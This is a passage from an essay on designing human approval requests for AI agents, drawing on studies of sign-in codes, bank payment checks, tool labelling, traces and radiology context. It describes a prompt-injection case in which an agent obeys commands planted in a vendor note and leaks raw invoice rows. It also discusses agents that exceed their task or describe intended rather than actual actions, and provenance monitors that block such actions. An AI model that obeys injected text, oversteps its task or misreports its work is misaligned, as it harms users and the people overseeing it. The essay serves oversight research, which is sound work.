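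A name also doesn't show which task a request belongs to. If records-helper is working for Maria and a colleague at the same time, both sets of requests have the same label. *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare and Confirm Method* (2025) tests a remedy for sign-ins with 65 people. The sign-in screen and the phone display the same unique code, and the person compares the two before approving. Jubur and colleagues had doubted that this would work, since people in earlier studies of pairing devices often confirmed a match without comparing. Microsoft's version makes the comparison harder to skip, because the person has to type the number. An agent's chat window could likewise display a number for Maria to enter when she approves an important action.

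An approver who notices an unfamiliar agent also needs to know what to do about it. Markert and colleagues had 229 people create accounts for what looked like a psychological test. Some later received an email about their own sign-in, and others received one about a sign-in they had not made. People recognized their own sign-ins from the device and location. But those who got the unexpected message were often unsure how to react, and only 22% of the people who should have changed their password did so. Maria's response is easier in one way, because the request has a button to refuse it. But if she refuses an agent she has never heard of, somebody still has to find out why its request involved the customer table, and the operator's name gives her a person to tell.

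### Unique names that somebody has checked

A label helps only if no other agent can have the same one. Extended Validation certificates did not ensure this, even though the issuing authorities checked the names. One researcher legally registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the well-known payments company Stripe, and obtained a certificate in that name. Another researcher obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", a name that in a browser's address bar looks like the result of a check.

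People may not notice a detail added to tell duplicate names apart. Browsers added one by printing a country code after the company's name. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a sign-in page for PayPal or the bank HSBC, with the code correct, missing, or changed to Mexico, Russia or Brazil. They found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt about signing in. No more than 8% of any group mentioned anything odd about the code. One person decided that "it seems legit" after noticing the Mexican code on PayPal's page.

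A firm therefore shouldn't rely on a suffix such as "(test-2)" to distinguish two agents called records-helper, one belonging to the data team and the other a trainee's test copy. It can instead refuse to register the second agent under that name.

The checking also has to cover whatever text the approver relies on. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 people a Google sign-in page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com, a link-shortening service. When asked to identify the website, 85% answered Google and 13% answered correctly. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, most of them meant to make the true domain stand out, but none significantly changed how comfortable people were signing in. The browser controls the address, but people looked below it, at content controlled by whoever built the page.

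An approval request is divided the same way. The application fills in the agent's label, and the model may write the explanation underneath. If that explanation opens with "records-helper here, finishing the cleanup you asked for", Maria may never look at the label, even if it correctly identifies the agent as address-checker.

Even a unique, verified name does not show how an agent will behave. The industry's guidelines for Extended Validation certificates state that a certificate is not meant to show that its holder is law-abiding, trustworthy or safe. Similarly, the data team can prove that a request comes from records-helper, but the agent may still be about to delete the wrong customers' records.

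### A familiar name and a friendly one

A name may also make people more trusting without giving them any information. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put people in a driving simulator. Some drove a normal car, some had a self-driving car, and some had a comparable self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the car with the human features more than the plain self-driving one, although it drove no better.

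The study gave the car a name, a voice and a gender together, so the effect of the name alone is unknown. It also had no safe and unsafe versions of the car to compare, so it measured something closer to people's readiness to approve than their ability to tell safe from unsafe. The result is still a reason to be wary of renaming records-helper "Riley from Records", which would add warmth and remove the only hint of what the agent is.

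Trust in a familiar name has a better basis, since an agent that has made forty sensible requests has earned some trust. In a survey of practitioners, 57.0% said they grant permission more readily to a tool or vendor they trust. But the same trust extends to the agent's next request, which may go too far.

An invented example shows how this could cancel out much of the benefit of a name. Suppose again that 10 of every 1,000 requests are unacceptable and that approvers let through 60% of them, or 6, when no agent is named. Of the 10, 8 come from records-helper overreaching and 2 from an agent that shouldn't be involved at all. If the firm adds a verified name and every approver checks it, they reject both requests from the wrong agent, leaving 4.8 wrong approvals (60% of 8). But if the familiar name also raises approval of records-helper's unacceptable requests to 70%, the total rises to 5.6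 and two thirds of the gain is lost.

None of the experiments described here varied the agent's name on an AI agent's approval request, so the size of either effect in that setting is a guess. A test would need acceptable requests, overreach by the expected agent, and requests from the wrong agent, each with and without the name. It would also have to report approval rates separately for the two kinds of bad request. A pooled rate could make the name look useless even if it helped people reject every request from the wrong agent, or make it look helpful even if it made people careless about requests from the expected one.

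## The tool and the target of the action

Even when Maria is sure that a request comes from records-helper, she has to judge the action. The tool in the full request is `execute_sql`, which runs whatever database command the agent passes to it. It can count customers, correct a misspelled street or empty a table, so she can learn almost nothing about the action from the tool's name.

The command helps more, but it may not be enough. Suppose the data team keeps a test copy of the customer database, filled with invented customer records and reloaded every night. Records-helper could run the same command on the test copy or the real database.

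| | Test copy | Live database |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `execute_sql` | `execute_sql` |
| Command | delete customers whose last order was before 2021 | delete customers whose last order was before 2021 |
| Table | `customers` | `customers` |
| Rows deleted | 240 | 240 |
| What the firm loses | nothing, after tonight's reload | its records of 240 real customers |

A developer may choose the database when setting up the tool, so that the agent never has to name it in a call. The arguments then contain only the command, and a request that displays every argument looks the same for both databases. Approvers cannot tell the harmless deletion from the harmful one, so d′ is zero. If the request also included "live database" or "test copy", they could tell the two apart.

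The target can also make a harmless-sounding tool dangerous. A tool called `read_file` is harmless when it opens a lunch menu, but when it opens a list of passwords, it gives them to the agent.

### Working out what a tool does from its description

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for outside services to offer tools to an agent. Each tool comes with a name, a description and an input schema, which lists the arguments it accepts. The tool's developer writes all three, and no central authority checks that they fully describe what the tool does.

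*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well a language model could infer a tool's consequences from this material. Yan collected 538 tools and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each of the 120 with all the kinds of action it could perform, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the same tools. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 for the test.

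On those 100 unseen tools, the model's full set of action labels exactly matched the people's for 69.0%, and it got the main action right for 90.0%. A model can get the main action right and still make a serious mistake. For example, if a tool copies a file to a new folder and then deletes the original, a model that labels it only "modify" may have the main action right but has missed the deletion.

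Yan also compared the model with three simpler methods, using all 120 tools.

| Method | All action labels correct | Main action correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Looking for words such as "delete" in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Sorting tools into broad read, write and admin levels | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the labels of the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |

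A person who judges a tool by the verb in its name is doing something like the word search, usually without the description. That approach identifies the main action about three quarters of the time, but it misses or adds something for more than half of the tools.

To see how the model's mistakes would matter in practice, Yan simulated a user who had banned one kind of action, such as deletion. The system let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have let through. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the 14% to 11%, but raised the share of tools that caused a needless interruption or block from 4% to 7%. Asking didn't catch more mistakes because the model was usually confident when it was wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level at which the system would ask.

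The labels were also unstable for difficult tools. When Yan had the model label 10 difficult tools ten times each, 5 got different action labels on different runs. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time.

These error rates may be higher than they would be for everyday tools, because Yan chose hard cases. They may also miss some errors, because the people who supplied the correct answers also saw only the name, description and schema. If a tool did something that its developer had not mentioned, nobody would have counted it as an error. Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

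Better labels still wouldn't solve Maria's problem. The system labels a tool when the agent discovers it, before any call is made. Correct labels for `execute_sql` would include both reading and deleting. If Maria asked to be consulted before any deletion, the system would interrupt her each time records-helper counted rows, and the labels would be the same when it was about to delete 240 rows.

### What people say they look at

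Phone permissions raised a similar problem years before AI agents did. Permission to read a person's contacts, for example, would let an app look up one friend's number or copy the whole address book. Yan cites a 2012 study of Android permissions by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues as evidence that people may overlook or misunderstand permissions. Later research on Android found that people's willingness to grant access also depended on context. People can tell from a permission's name which resource an app can reach, but they also want to know what the app is doing with it at that moment.

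Phone makers have largely moved from asking for permission when people install an app to asking when the app needs access to a resource. This gives people more context, but an app uses only a few resources, whereas an agent can choose among many tools and change its plan during a task.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who work in software how they handle requests from agents. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

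| What respondents said they do | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the named file | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The named file is the target in many coding tasks, so it is worrying that fewer than a third chose it. However, some who said they read requests carefully may have thought this already covered the file.

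All of these figures are self-reports, and the wording of a question can change the answers. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, compared with the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. Similarly, 73.0% of the full survey sample said they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. Salerno and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate how well they understand a topic. Their respondents also work with software for a living, so a sales manager would probably learn less from a command or a file path than they would.

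The survey is better evidence of what people want to know. In it, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% said the same when the access had clear limits. In Maria's case, respondents would want to know whether the table is a test copy and how many rows the command can reach.

Respondents' general rules about tools also conflict with their rules about targets. Nearly all (98.1%) were more comfortable with read-only permissions, but 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. At least 64 of the 107 must therefore have given both answers. Both rules apply to a request to read a file of customers' medical details, and a respondent who noticed only the word "read" would apply the wrong one.

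Approval of deletion also depends on the target. Among the respondents, 69.2% were less likely to grant permission to delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. But an interviewee who was wary of deletion also relied on backups and Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes. An agent had once asked this person for permission to delete the C drive, which usually holds the operating system on a Windows computer, using the same verb it would have used for a temporary file.

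A target can also be too broad. Another interviewee asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and the agent changed other projects too. The agent had a reason to use the workspace, but the approval covered far more than the task. "Allow changes to the customer database?" is also too broad if records-helper only needs to change one column of one table.

### Which data goes to which tool

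When an agent shares personal information, the approver has to consider both the data and the tool that will receive it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions with vignettes, short descriptions of imagined situations. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train a fictional personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for travel, banking, health and other purposes, choosing to share always, share this once, refuse this once or never share. Five of the questions included data the task didn't need.

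People treated the same tool differently depending on what was in it. For a cloud drive, they chose "always share" in 17.8% of decisions about travel, where the drive always held documents such as passport scans, and in 27.9% of decisions about social life. For a calendar, they chose it in 43.9% of travel decisions. People were probably worried about sharing the passport rather than distrustful of cloud drives in general.

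An unfamiliar description had the opposite effect. People shared "Workspace Name", a harmless detail used by the messaging service Slack, in 88.9% of the cases where the task didn't need it. They were much more careful with Social Security numbers, refusing to share them about 46.3% of the time even when a task required them. People seem to have judged the data by how sensitive it sounded, which is sensible but doesn't show whether the task needs the data.

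Wu and colleagues also had participants select the data they thought the assistant would need, which made it possible to compare these beliefs with what participants later shared. The sharing rates below combine "always" and "this once".

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 88.9% |
| yes | no | 67.1% |
| no | yes | 78.4% |
| no | no | 37.6% |

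When people thought the task needed the data, they shared it at nearly the same rate whether they were right (88.9%) or wrong (78.4%), which gives a d′ of only 0.43. When they judged the need correctly, they shared needed data 88.9% of the time and unneeded data 37.6% of the time, for a d′ of 1.54. Participants' beliefs were not randomly assigned, so some of this difference may come from the data or the people. It still suggests that naming the data and the tool is of limited use to someone who doesn't understand what the task requires.

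People who had correctly judged the data to be unnecessary still chose to share it in more than a third of their decisions. The researchers had asked about privacy beforehand and warned participants that the assistant might request too much, which may have made them more cautious. But no real passport or bank account was at risk, and people might be warier with their own.

### Noticing a changed account number

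Bank payments test more cleanly whether people check a target, because the researcher knows the one correct account. Some banks text the payer the payment details and a code. The payer is supposed to compare the details with the payment they meant to make, then type the code into the bank's website. If malicious software on the payer's computer has changed the account number, the text message will show the changed number.

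AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues studied this method in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008). According to a later summary by Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang in *Display Security for Online Transactions* (2010), 21% of people failed to notice when half the digits in the account number had changed. When only one digit in eight had changed, 61% of the altered payments went through.

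The phone showed the correct information in every case. A request can therefore show the exact target and still give little protection if the approver has to compare long strings. International account numbers can have up to 30 digits, and database names can be just as hard to compare. Maria could easily read `crm_eu_prod_02` as `crm_eu_prod_03`.

People also need something trustworthy to compare the target with. In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (Haupert and Gabert, 2019), 100 online banking customers paid two invoices using the same type of approval they used with their own bank. For the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the account number and also put the false one on the bank's confirmation page. Many participants compared the details with that page instead of the original invoice, so everything seemed to match. Most participants didn't check the payment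 at all.

Maria could make the same mistake by checking an approval request against records-helper's summary in the chat. If the agent has misunderstood which database she meant, the request and the summary are both likely to name the wrong one. She needs to compare the request with her original instruction, or with something else the agent didn't write.

*IntegriScreen* (2020) reported a much better result. In a preliminary study, participants filled in forms for online bank transfers while the researchers' software changed some of the values. They noticed 51 of the 56 changes (91.1%), although nobody had told them what kinds of attack to expect. They were working on the form and could see the values change, while people in the text-message experiment had to find the difference later, on another device. This probably explains much of the gap, though the studies differed in other ways. An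 agent's approver is usually in the harder position, because the agent fills in the target and the approver sees only the finished request.

The figures from these experiments cover only altered payments, so they don't give a d′.

### Making the comparison easier or doing it for people

Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, suggest that people miss altered payments partly because they see what they expect to see. They propose a small device that displays the account number and amount while reading them aloud. In trials of a software version, people accepted fewer subtly altered payments than with a device that only displayed the details, but they still accepted some.

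With another device, which many German banks used at the time, customers retype some of the payment details, and the device calculates a code from what they typed. If the bank has received different details, the code doesn't match and the bank stops the payment. A typing mistake therefore leads to a refused payment, whereas a mistake in comparing two numbers can send money to a thief.

An agent's application could copy this idea for its most serious actions. Before showing the request, it could ask Maria whether she expects records-helper to change the test copy or the live database, and stop the call if her answer doesn't match the actual target. This would turn some wrong approvals into wrong refusals, which are easier to correct when the action is a deletion. If the words "live database" were already on the screen, she could copy them instead of answering from her own understanding of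 the task, as some people retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and then installed the program.

Alzomai and colleagues propose that the payer photograph the payment on the computer screen so that the phone, instead of the payer, can check the text against the bank's message. In 60 attempts by 12 people, the phone turned the photograph into usable text 49 times. An agent's application can read the target directly, without a photograph. It could keep a list of the databases that Maria's task is supposed to involve and flag any call outside it. This check would not detect that records-helper was about to delete the wrong rows in the right database.

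Under European Union payment rules, people paying online must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code stops working. Approval requests for agents need the same guarantee that the action that runs is the one the approver allowed. But this guarantee wouldn't have protected the people who missed the altered digits in their text messages, because they were shown the wrong account and approved it.

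### Checking the payee's name

A bank can also describe the target in terms people recognize. In Britain, Confirmation of Payee compares the name a payer types with the name on the receiving account, and the bank warns the payer if they don't match. People may well notice a wrong name even if they would miss a wrong digit in the account number.

*Beyond Regulators’ Concerns, Facebook’s Libra Cryptocurrency Faces another Big Challenge*, on the research blog Bentham's Gaze, argues that these warnings will often be wrong. For example, a plumber's account may be in her own name while her invoices carry her firm's name. If the two names are very different, the payer gets no further details and can't easily tell an innocent mismatch from fraud.

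Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 payments are going to a fraudster's account, and that a name check flags 8 of them, or 80%. It also flags 400 honest payments, about 4% of the rest, because they are going to accounts under unexpected names. The check separates the payments quite well, but only 8 of its 408 warnings, or about 2%, are about fraud, so a payer who ignored every warning would nearly always be right.

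An application that flagged every unfamiliar target for Maria would have the same weakness. She could handle the warnings better if they explained the mismatch. For example, she could check a warning such as "This is the live database, and your earlier requests were for the test copy," but she would have to guess the reason for one that read only "Unrecognized target."

Bentham's Gaze also points out that a voluntary British code excused banks from liability for certain scams if they had shown the customer a warning. Such a bank benefits from showing the warning even if customers don't understand it. A software company could likewise print the name of a database in small type and later blame Maria for approving the deletion.

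### The consequence in plain language and the exact call

Besides the command, the request should describe the consequence in ordinary words. For participants who didn't work in software, Yan wrote descriptions such as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35" and "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", with the technical name of the tool behind an icon. A reader can tell from each description what will happen and to what, though participants still approved many actions that went beyond the task.

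For records-helper, the plain description could be: "Permanently delete 240 customers from the live database. No backup exists." The command doesn't include the number of customers or the lack of a backup. The word "permanently" is useful only if the application has checked that the deletion can't be undone. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests include whether an action can be undone and how, and would reserve stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. Otherwise an approver has to treat deleting a temporary copy as seriously as losing the original.

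The exact call is still necessary because a plain description can fit several actions. A user might have three old timesheets, and only the file's full path would identify the one that the agent is about to delete. A description can also be slightly wrong. Suppose records-helper describes its action as deleting customers who have not ordered since 2020, but the command is this:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2021-01-01' OR last_order IS NULL`

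The last four words also select customers with no recorded order, including any who only opened their account yesterday. The description gives no hint of this problem, which someone who can read the command could spot at once. In one experiment, wrong approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3% when people could see the exact arguments, which is some evidence that exact details help with agents' requests too.

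Maria might overlook `IS NULL`. But if the request includes the command, she can forward it to the data team before she answers, and they can check what it would do. If it includes only the description, they can't judge the action any better than she can.

The accuracy of the plain description also depends on who writes it. If a model's command does something other than what was intended, the model will probably describe the intended action, which misleads Maria when she most needs an accurate description. The application can independently supply some of the facts, such as which database the tool is connected to and how many rows match, which it can count without deleting them. If records-helper has written "240 customers" and the count is 1,900, the application should hold back the request until the agent corrects it, so that Maria doesn't have to decide which number to believe.

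## The user's instructions and the earlier steps as background

A request can name the right agent, the exact call and the true target and still give the approver no sign that the action is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from bookkeeping. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which somebody has planted commands, an attack known as prompt injection, and it obeys them by copying raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

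Nothing in this request looks wrong, because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. To see the problem, the approver has to know both that the user allowed only totals to be sent and that the file contains raw rows. Either fact alone would probably not be enough, because someone who knows only the instruction may assume that a file called "report" holds the totals, and someone who knows only about the raw rows may think an auditor should have them.

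Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which an approver can recognize only by connecting the proposed call to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the call itself.

In other cases the approver needs only one of the two facts. If Maria asked for a list of inactive customers and records-helper proposes to delete them, she needs only her instruction to see that the agent is overstepping it. But suppose she told it to keep a copy of anything it deletes. Records-helper saves the 240 customers to `temp_0412.csv`, deletes them from the database, and an hour later asks to delete `temp_0412.csv` while tidying up. Maria remembers her instruction, but she needs to be shown the earlier step to know that this file is the copy.

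Earlier steps can also make an alarming action acceptable. Deleting 240 customer records is much less worrying if the agent has just backed them up. So background could, in principle, reduce wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals.

### Four displays of the same requests

To test this, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six acceptable and six unacceptable, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests came from tasks of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

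The first display showed only a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The fourth display, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, presented the same facts as the third in a different arrangement. It quoted the instruction at the top and put the pending action beside the agent's earlier steps. A short statement just above the buttons connected the action to those steps. In the invoice case, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The display highlighted the steps behind the statement, and people could open them to check. It never labelled an action as a violation, so people had to compare the statement with the instruction themselves.

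The table includes d′ (discrimination) and c (readiness to approve, where lower means more ready). Both are calculated from the pooled counts because the researchers reported neither.

| Display | Approved acceptable | Approved unacceptable | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 1.26 | −0.75 | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 1.45 | −0.56 | 23.4 s |
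| With instruction and log | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 1.60 | −0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 1.77 | −0.19 | 33.2 s |

From the first display to the last, people became better at telling acceptable requests from unacceptable ones and less willing to approve any request. A rough calculation separates the two changes. If people had only become more cautious, with c moving from −0.75 to −0.19 while d′ stayed at 1.26, they would have approved about 33% of the unacceptable requests and 79% of the acceptable ones. They actually approved 24.2% and 85.8%. Greater caution therefore explains a good part of the drop in wrong approvals, and better discrimination limited the rise in refusals of acceptable requests.

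Suppose again that 10 requests in 1,000 are unacceptable. If people answered at the same rates as in the experiment, the results would be:

| Display | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 5.5 | 82 |
| With exact arguments | 4.3 | 99 |
| With instruction and log | 3.3 | 124 |
| Ledger | 2.4 | 140 |

Moving from the short description to the ledger prevents about 3 wrong approvals but adds 58 wrong refusals, or roughly 19 for each wrong approval prevented. It also doubles the time people spend on a typical request.

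These rates probably wouldn't hold in an office, because half the requests in the experiment were unacceptable. People who see a bad request once a week have much less reason to look for one.

The advantage of the ledger over the log is also uncertain. After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the ledger reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For acceptable requests, they estimate a drop of 1.7 points, with an interval from a drop of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5. The difference between the first display and the last is larger, at 31 points, but its exact size is also uncertain because only 20 people saw each display. The researchers had not registered their analyses in advance and describe them as exploratory.

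### The instruction, the log, or both

The third display added the instruction and the log together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. A better test would have four versions: neither, the instruction alone, the log alone, and both.

The first two displays didn't include the user's restriction, so people had no rule to check the action against. Once the restriction appeared, d′ rose only from 1.45 to 1.60, a smaller improvement than one would expect, and people took about 15 seconds longer over each decision. This may be partly because the log is in time order, so the reader has to find the decisive step among a dozen others.

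How much the instruction helps probably also depends on who is reading. The volunteers were judging tasks that other people had supposedly set, so they were in the position of Maria's colleague in Slack, who has never seen the conversation. Maria wrote her instruction that morning, so she may gain little from seeing it again and a lot from the log, while her colleague needs both.

The ledger didn't help in the most complex cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unacceptable requests whether they saw the ledger or the log. Thirty decisions are too few to be conclusive, but the researchers' explanation is plausible: one short statement may be too compressed for a file that has passed through several others. They suggest using a small diagram or a step-by-step account instead.

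The ledger also needs software that can find the connection. The researchers built a monitor that records each call the agent makes and what the call does, without relying on the agent's account. When the agent writes a new file after reading three others, the monitor treats the new file as descended from all three, even if the agent used only one. Before an important action, the monitor compares this ancestry with what the user allowed. If part of the record is missing, it reports the gap as a separate result from "allowed" or "violation".

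The researchers tested the monitor on 120 violations and 120 harmless actions. It raised an alert for 107 of the violations, missed 7, and reported missing evidence for the other 6. It raised false alerts for 5 of the harmless actions. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's instruction, the monitor had to judge actions by how sensitive they were in general instead of by what the user had forbidden. It then caught only 30 of the 80 cumulative violations, down from 69, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15.

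If the software can detect most violations, it can also block them without asking anyone. In 120 runs in which one agent encountered planted commands, blocking cut the number of forbidden actions that took place from 52 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, compared with 104 without blocking. The researchers suggest that a person might then see only the cases in which the monitor lacks evidence. This would be harder in an office where several systems keep no record of what the agent did. With part of the record missing, the monitor found 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every uncertain action cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

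In the experiment with volunteers, every statement in the ledger was correct. Nobody yet knows how people respond when the software states the connection incorrectly or omits it. Someone who has learned to rely on these statements might take a missing one as a sign that all is well and approve the action more readily than someone who had never seen a ledger.

### Reading the agent's steps and feeling sure

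In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people use a record of an agent's steps, which they call a trace. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants had much the same background information as an approver would, but they were mostly checking a web-browsing agent's finished work rather than judging an action before it happened.

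The first study used the agent's ordinary trace, which described each action and included screenshots of the pages it visited. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent didn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and several checked it only if the final answer looked odd.

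In the second study, the researchers replaced the long trace with shorter summaries, including a flowchart of the agent's steps and a checklist of what a correct answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart and 65% with the checklist. This comparison is weak because each summary came with different questions.

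Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The same could easily happen with an approval request. Suppose Maria reads that records-helper counted the matching rows, checked the cut-off date and prepared the deletion. It would take the same steps before a good deletion and before one that strands three refund claims. An orderly list of steps can make her more willing to approve without helping her tell which kind of deletion this is.

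In the third study, the researchers linked a checklist to the full trace and compared it with the trace alone. People judged 48 answers with each version, half of them wrong. They were right about 35 with the ordinary trace (72.9%) and 37 with the new one (77.1%). Working back from the published averages, they seem to have accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both versions. Their confidence did change, as these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show:

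| What the person did | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People who accepted a wrong answer had doubts when they saw the ordinary trace, but with the checklist they felt as sure as people who accepted a correct one. This matters if a firm relies on approvers to ask for help when they are unsure. The ratings for wrong answers come from only 11 decisions in each version, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

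Green check marks may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand and ticked every requirement that the agent reported meeting in its trace, even if the report was false. The ticks could therefore look like an independent inspection even though they came from the agent's own account. But people who correctly rejected an answer did so faster with the checklist, taking about 230 seconds on average compared with 271 without it.

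These studies also suggest that quoting only the original instruction may not be enough, because participants changed their minds while the agent worked. Some added dishes to a food order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format once they saw the first result. If an approval request quotes only Maria's first message, an action she asked for later could look like overreach, so the request should also quote her changes.

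Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence among 36 people who used a coding agent to write short programs. In 71 of the programs, the supplied tests missed a defect. People fixed 28 of these. For 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the compulsory tests, but in 23 of those the extra check was general, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program, for example, ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a customer's charges. A person could expose this fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal it.

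### A doctor's note beside an X-ray

Radiologists have studied the value of background information since at least the 1960s. When a doctor sends a patient for a scan, the request usually includes clinical information, such as symptoms, medical history or a suspected diagnosis. This information could help the radiologist find a disease, or make her more inclined to report one whether or not it is there.

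*Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 articles in which the same people read the same tests both ways. Clinical information generally made them more accurate, and none of the articles found a significant loss of accuracy. The benefit was smaller when the information was real than when researchers had made it up for the study, so testing an approval request with perfectly chosen background may overstate how much background helps in practice.

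*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* by Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), a later review of 20 studies, includes two experiments that found very different effects. In one, seven readers looked for subtle fractures in foot X-rays, first with a written history and later with a drawing that marked where the foot hurt. With the drawing, they found 73% of the fractures, up from 67%, and correctly cleared 94% of the unbroken feet, up from 93%. Calculated the same way as for approvals, d′ rose from about 1.92 to 2.17, and the readers' readiness to report a fracture barely changed.

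The other experiment used chest X-rays and a history that suggested a particular abnormality. Readers found 84% of the abnormalities with the suggestive history and 38% with an unrelated one. But they also reported nine abnormalities that weren't there, and the history had suggested all nine. The radiologist knew where to look in both experiments, but with the suggestive history she also knew what her colleague expected her to find.

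Incorrect background can mislead people. In a study of CT scans that Castillo and colleagues describe, radiologists wrote 100 reports knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, then saw the original request and changed 19 of them. Most of the changes made the reports more accurate. But the request contained incorrect information in five cases, and in three of those the new report was worse. An approval request that quotes an outdated instruction, or leaves a deletion out of the log, could similarly mislead an approver who would have judged the action correctly with no background.

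The order may matter as well. In another of the reviewed studies, nine readers looked at children's X-rays without a history, with a history they read first, and with a history they read afterwards. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.675 without the history, 0.745 when they read it first, and 0.693 when they read it afterwards. Reading it afterwards was not significantly better than having no history. This is a modest argument for putting the user's instruction above the proposed action, as the ledger does. However, an approver has only a few lines to search, so the order may make less difference than it does with an X-ray.

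People with less experience may gain the most from background. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three radiologists looked for tumors in the same CT scans before and after they received clinical information. Accuracy rose from 70% to 86% for the one with a year's experience, and from 85% to 92% for the one with 15 years. The study had only one radiologist at each level, so the difference may reflect the individuals rather than their experience. But it is consistent with the idea that a database administrator could spot a suspicious command unaided, while Maria needs to know what led up to it.

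Higher accuracy still doesn't prove that people read the image better. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* warns that a simple comparison can make prior information look helpful when it has biased the reader. If most patients with a certain history have the disease, a radiologist can improve her score by guessing from the history. The doctor who receives her report already knows the history and may then count it twice. The paper proposes measuring how accurate the history and report are together, and comparing the result when the radiologist knew the history with the result when she didn't.

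An approval request could produce the same illusion. Suppose it includes a note that records-helper's last 50 deletions were all fine. Approvers then approve some harmless deletions they would otherwise have refused, so their overall accuracy goes up, but they are no better at recognizing a bad deletion.

### A confession and a fingerprint

The best-known evidence that background can do harm comes from fingerprint examiners. Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) gave examiners pairs of prints that they themselves had earlier declared a match. The researchers suggested that the prints didn't match by linking them to a notorious case in which investigators had wrongly identified a man as the Madrid train bomber. According to a summary in The Psychologist, only one of the five examiners still found a match, three decided that the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

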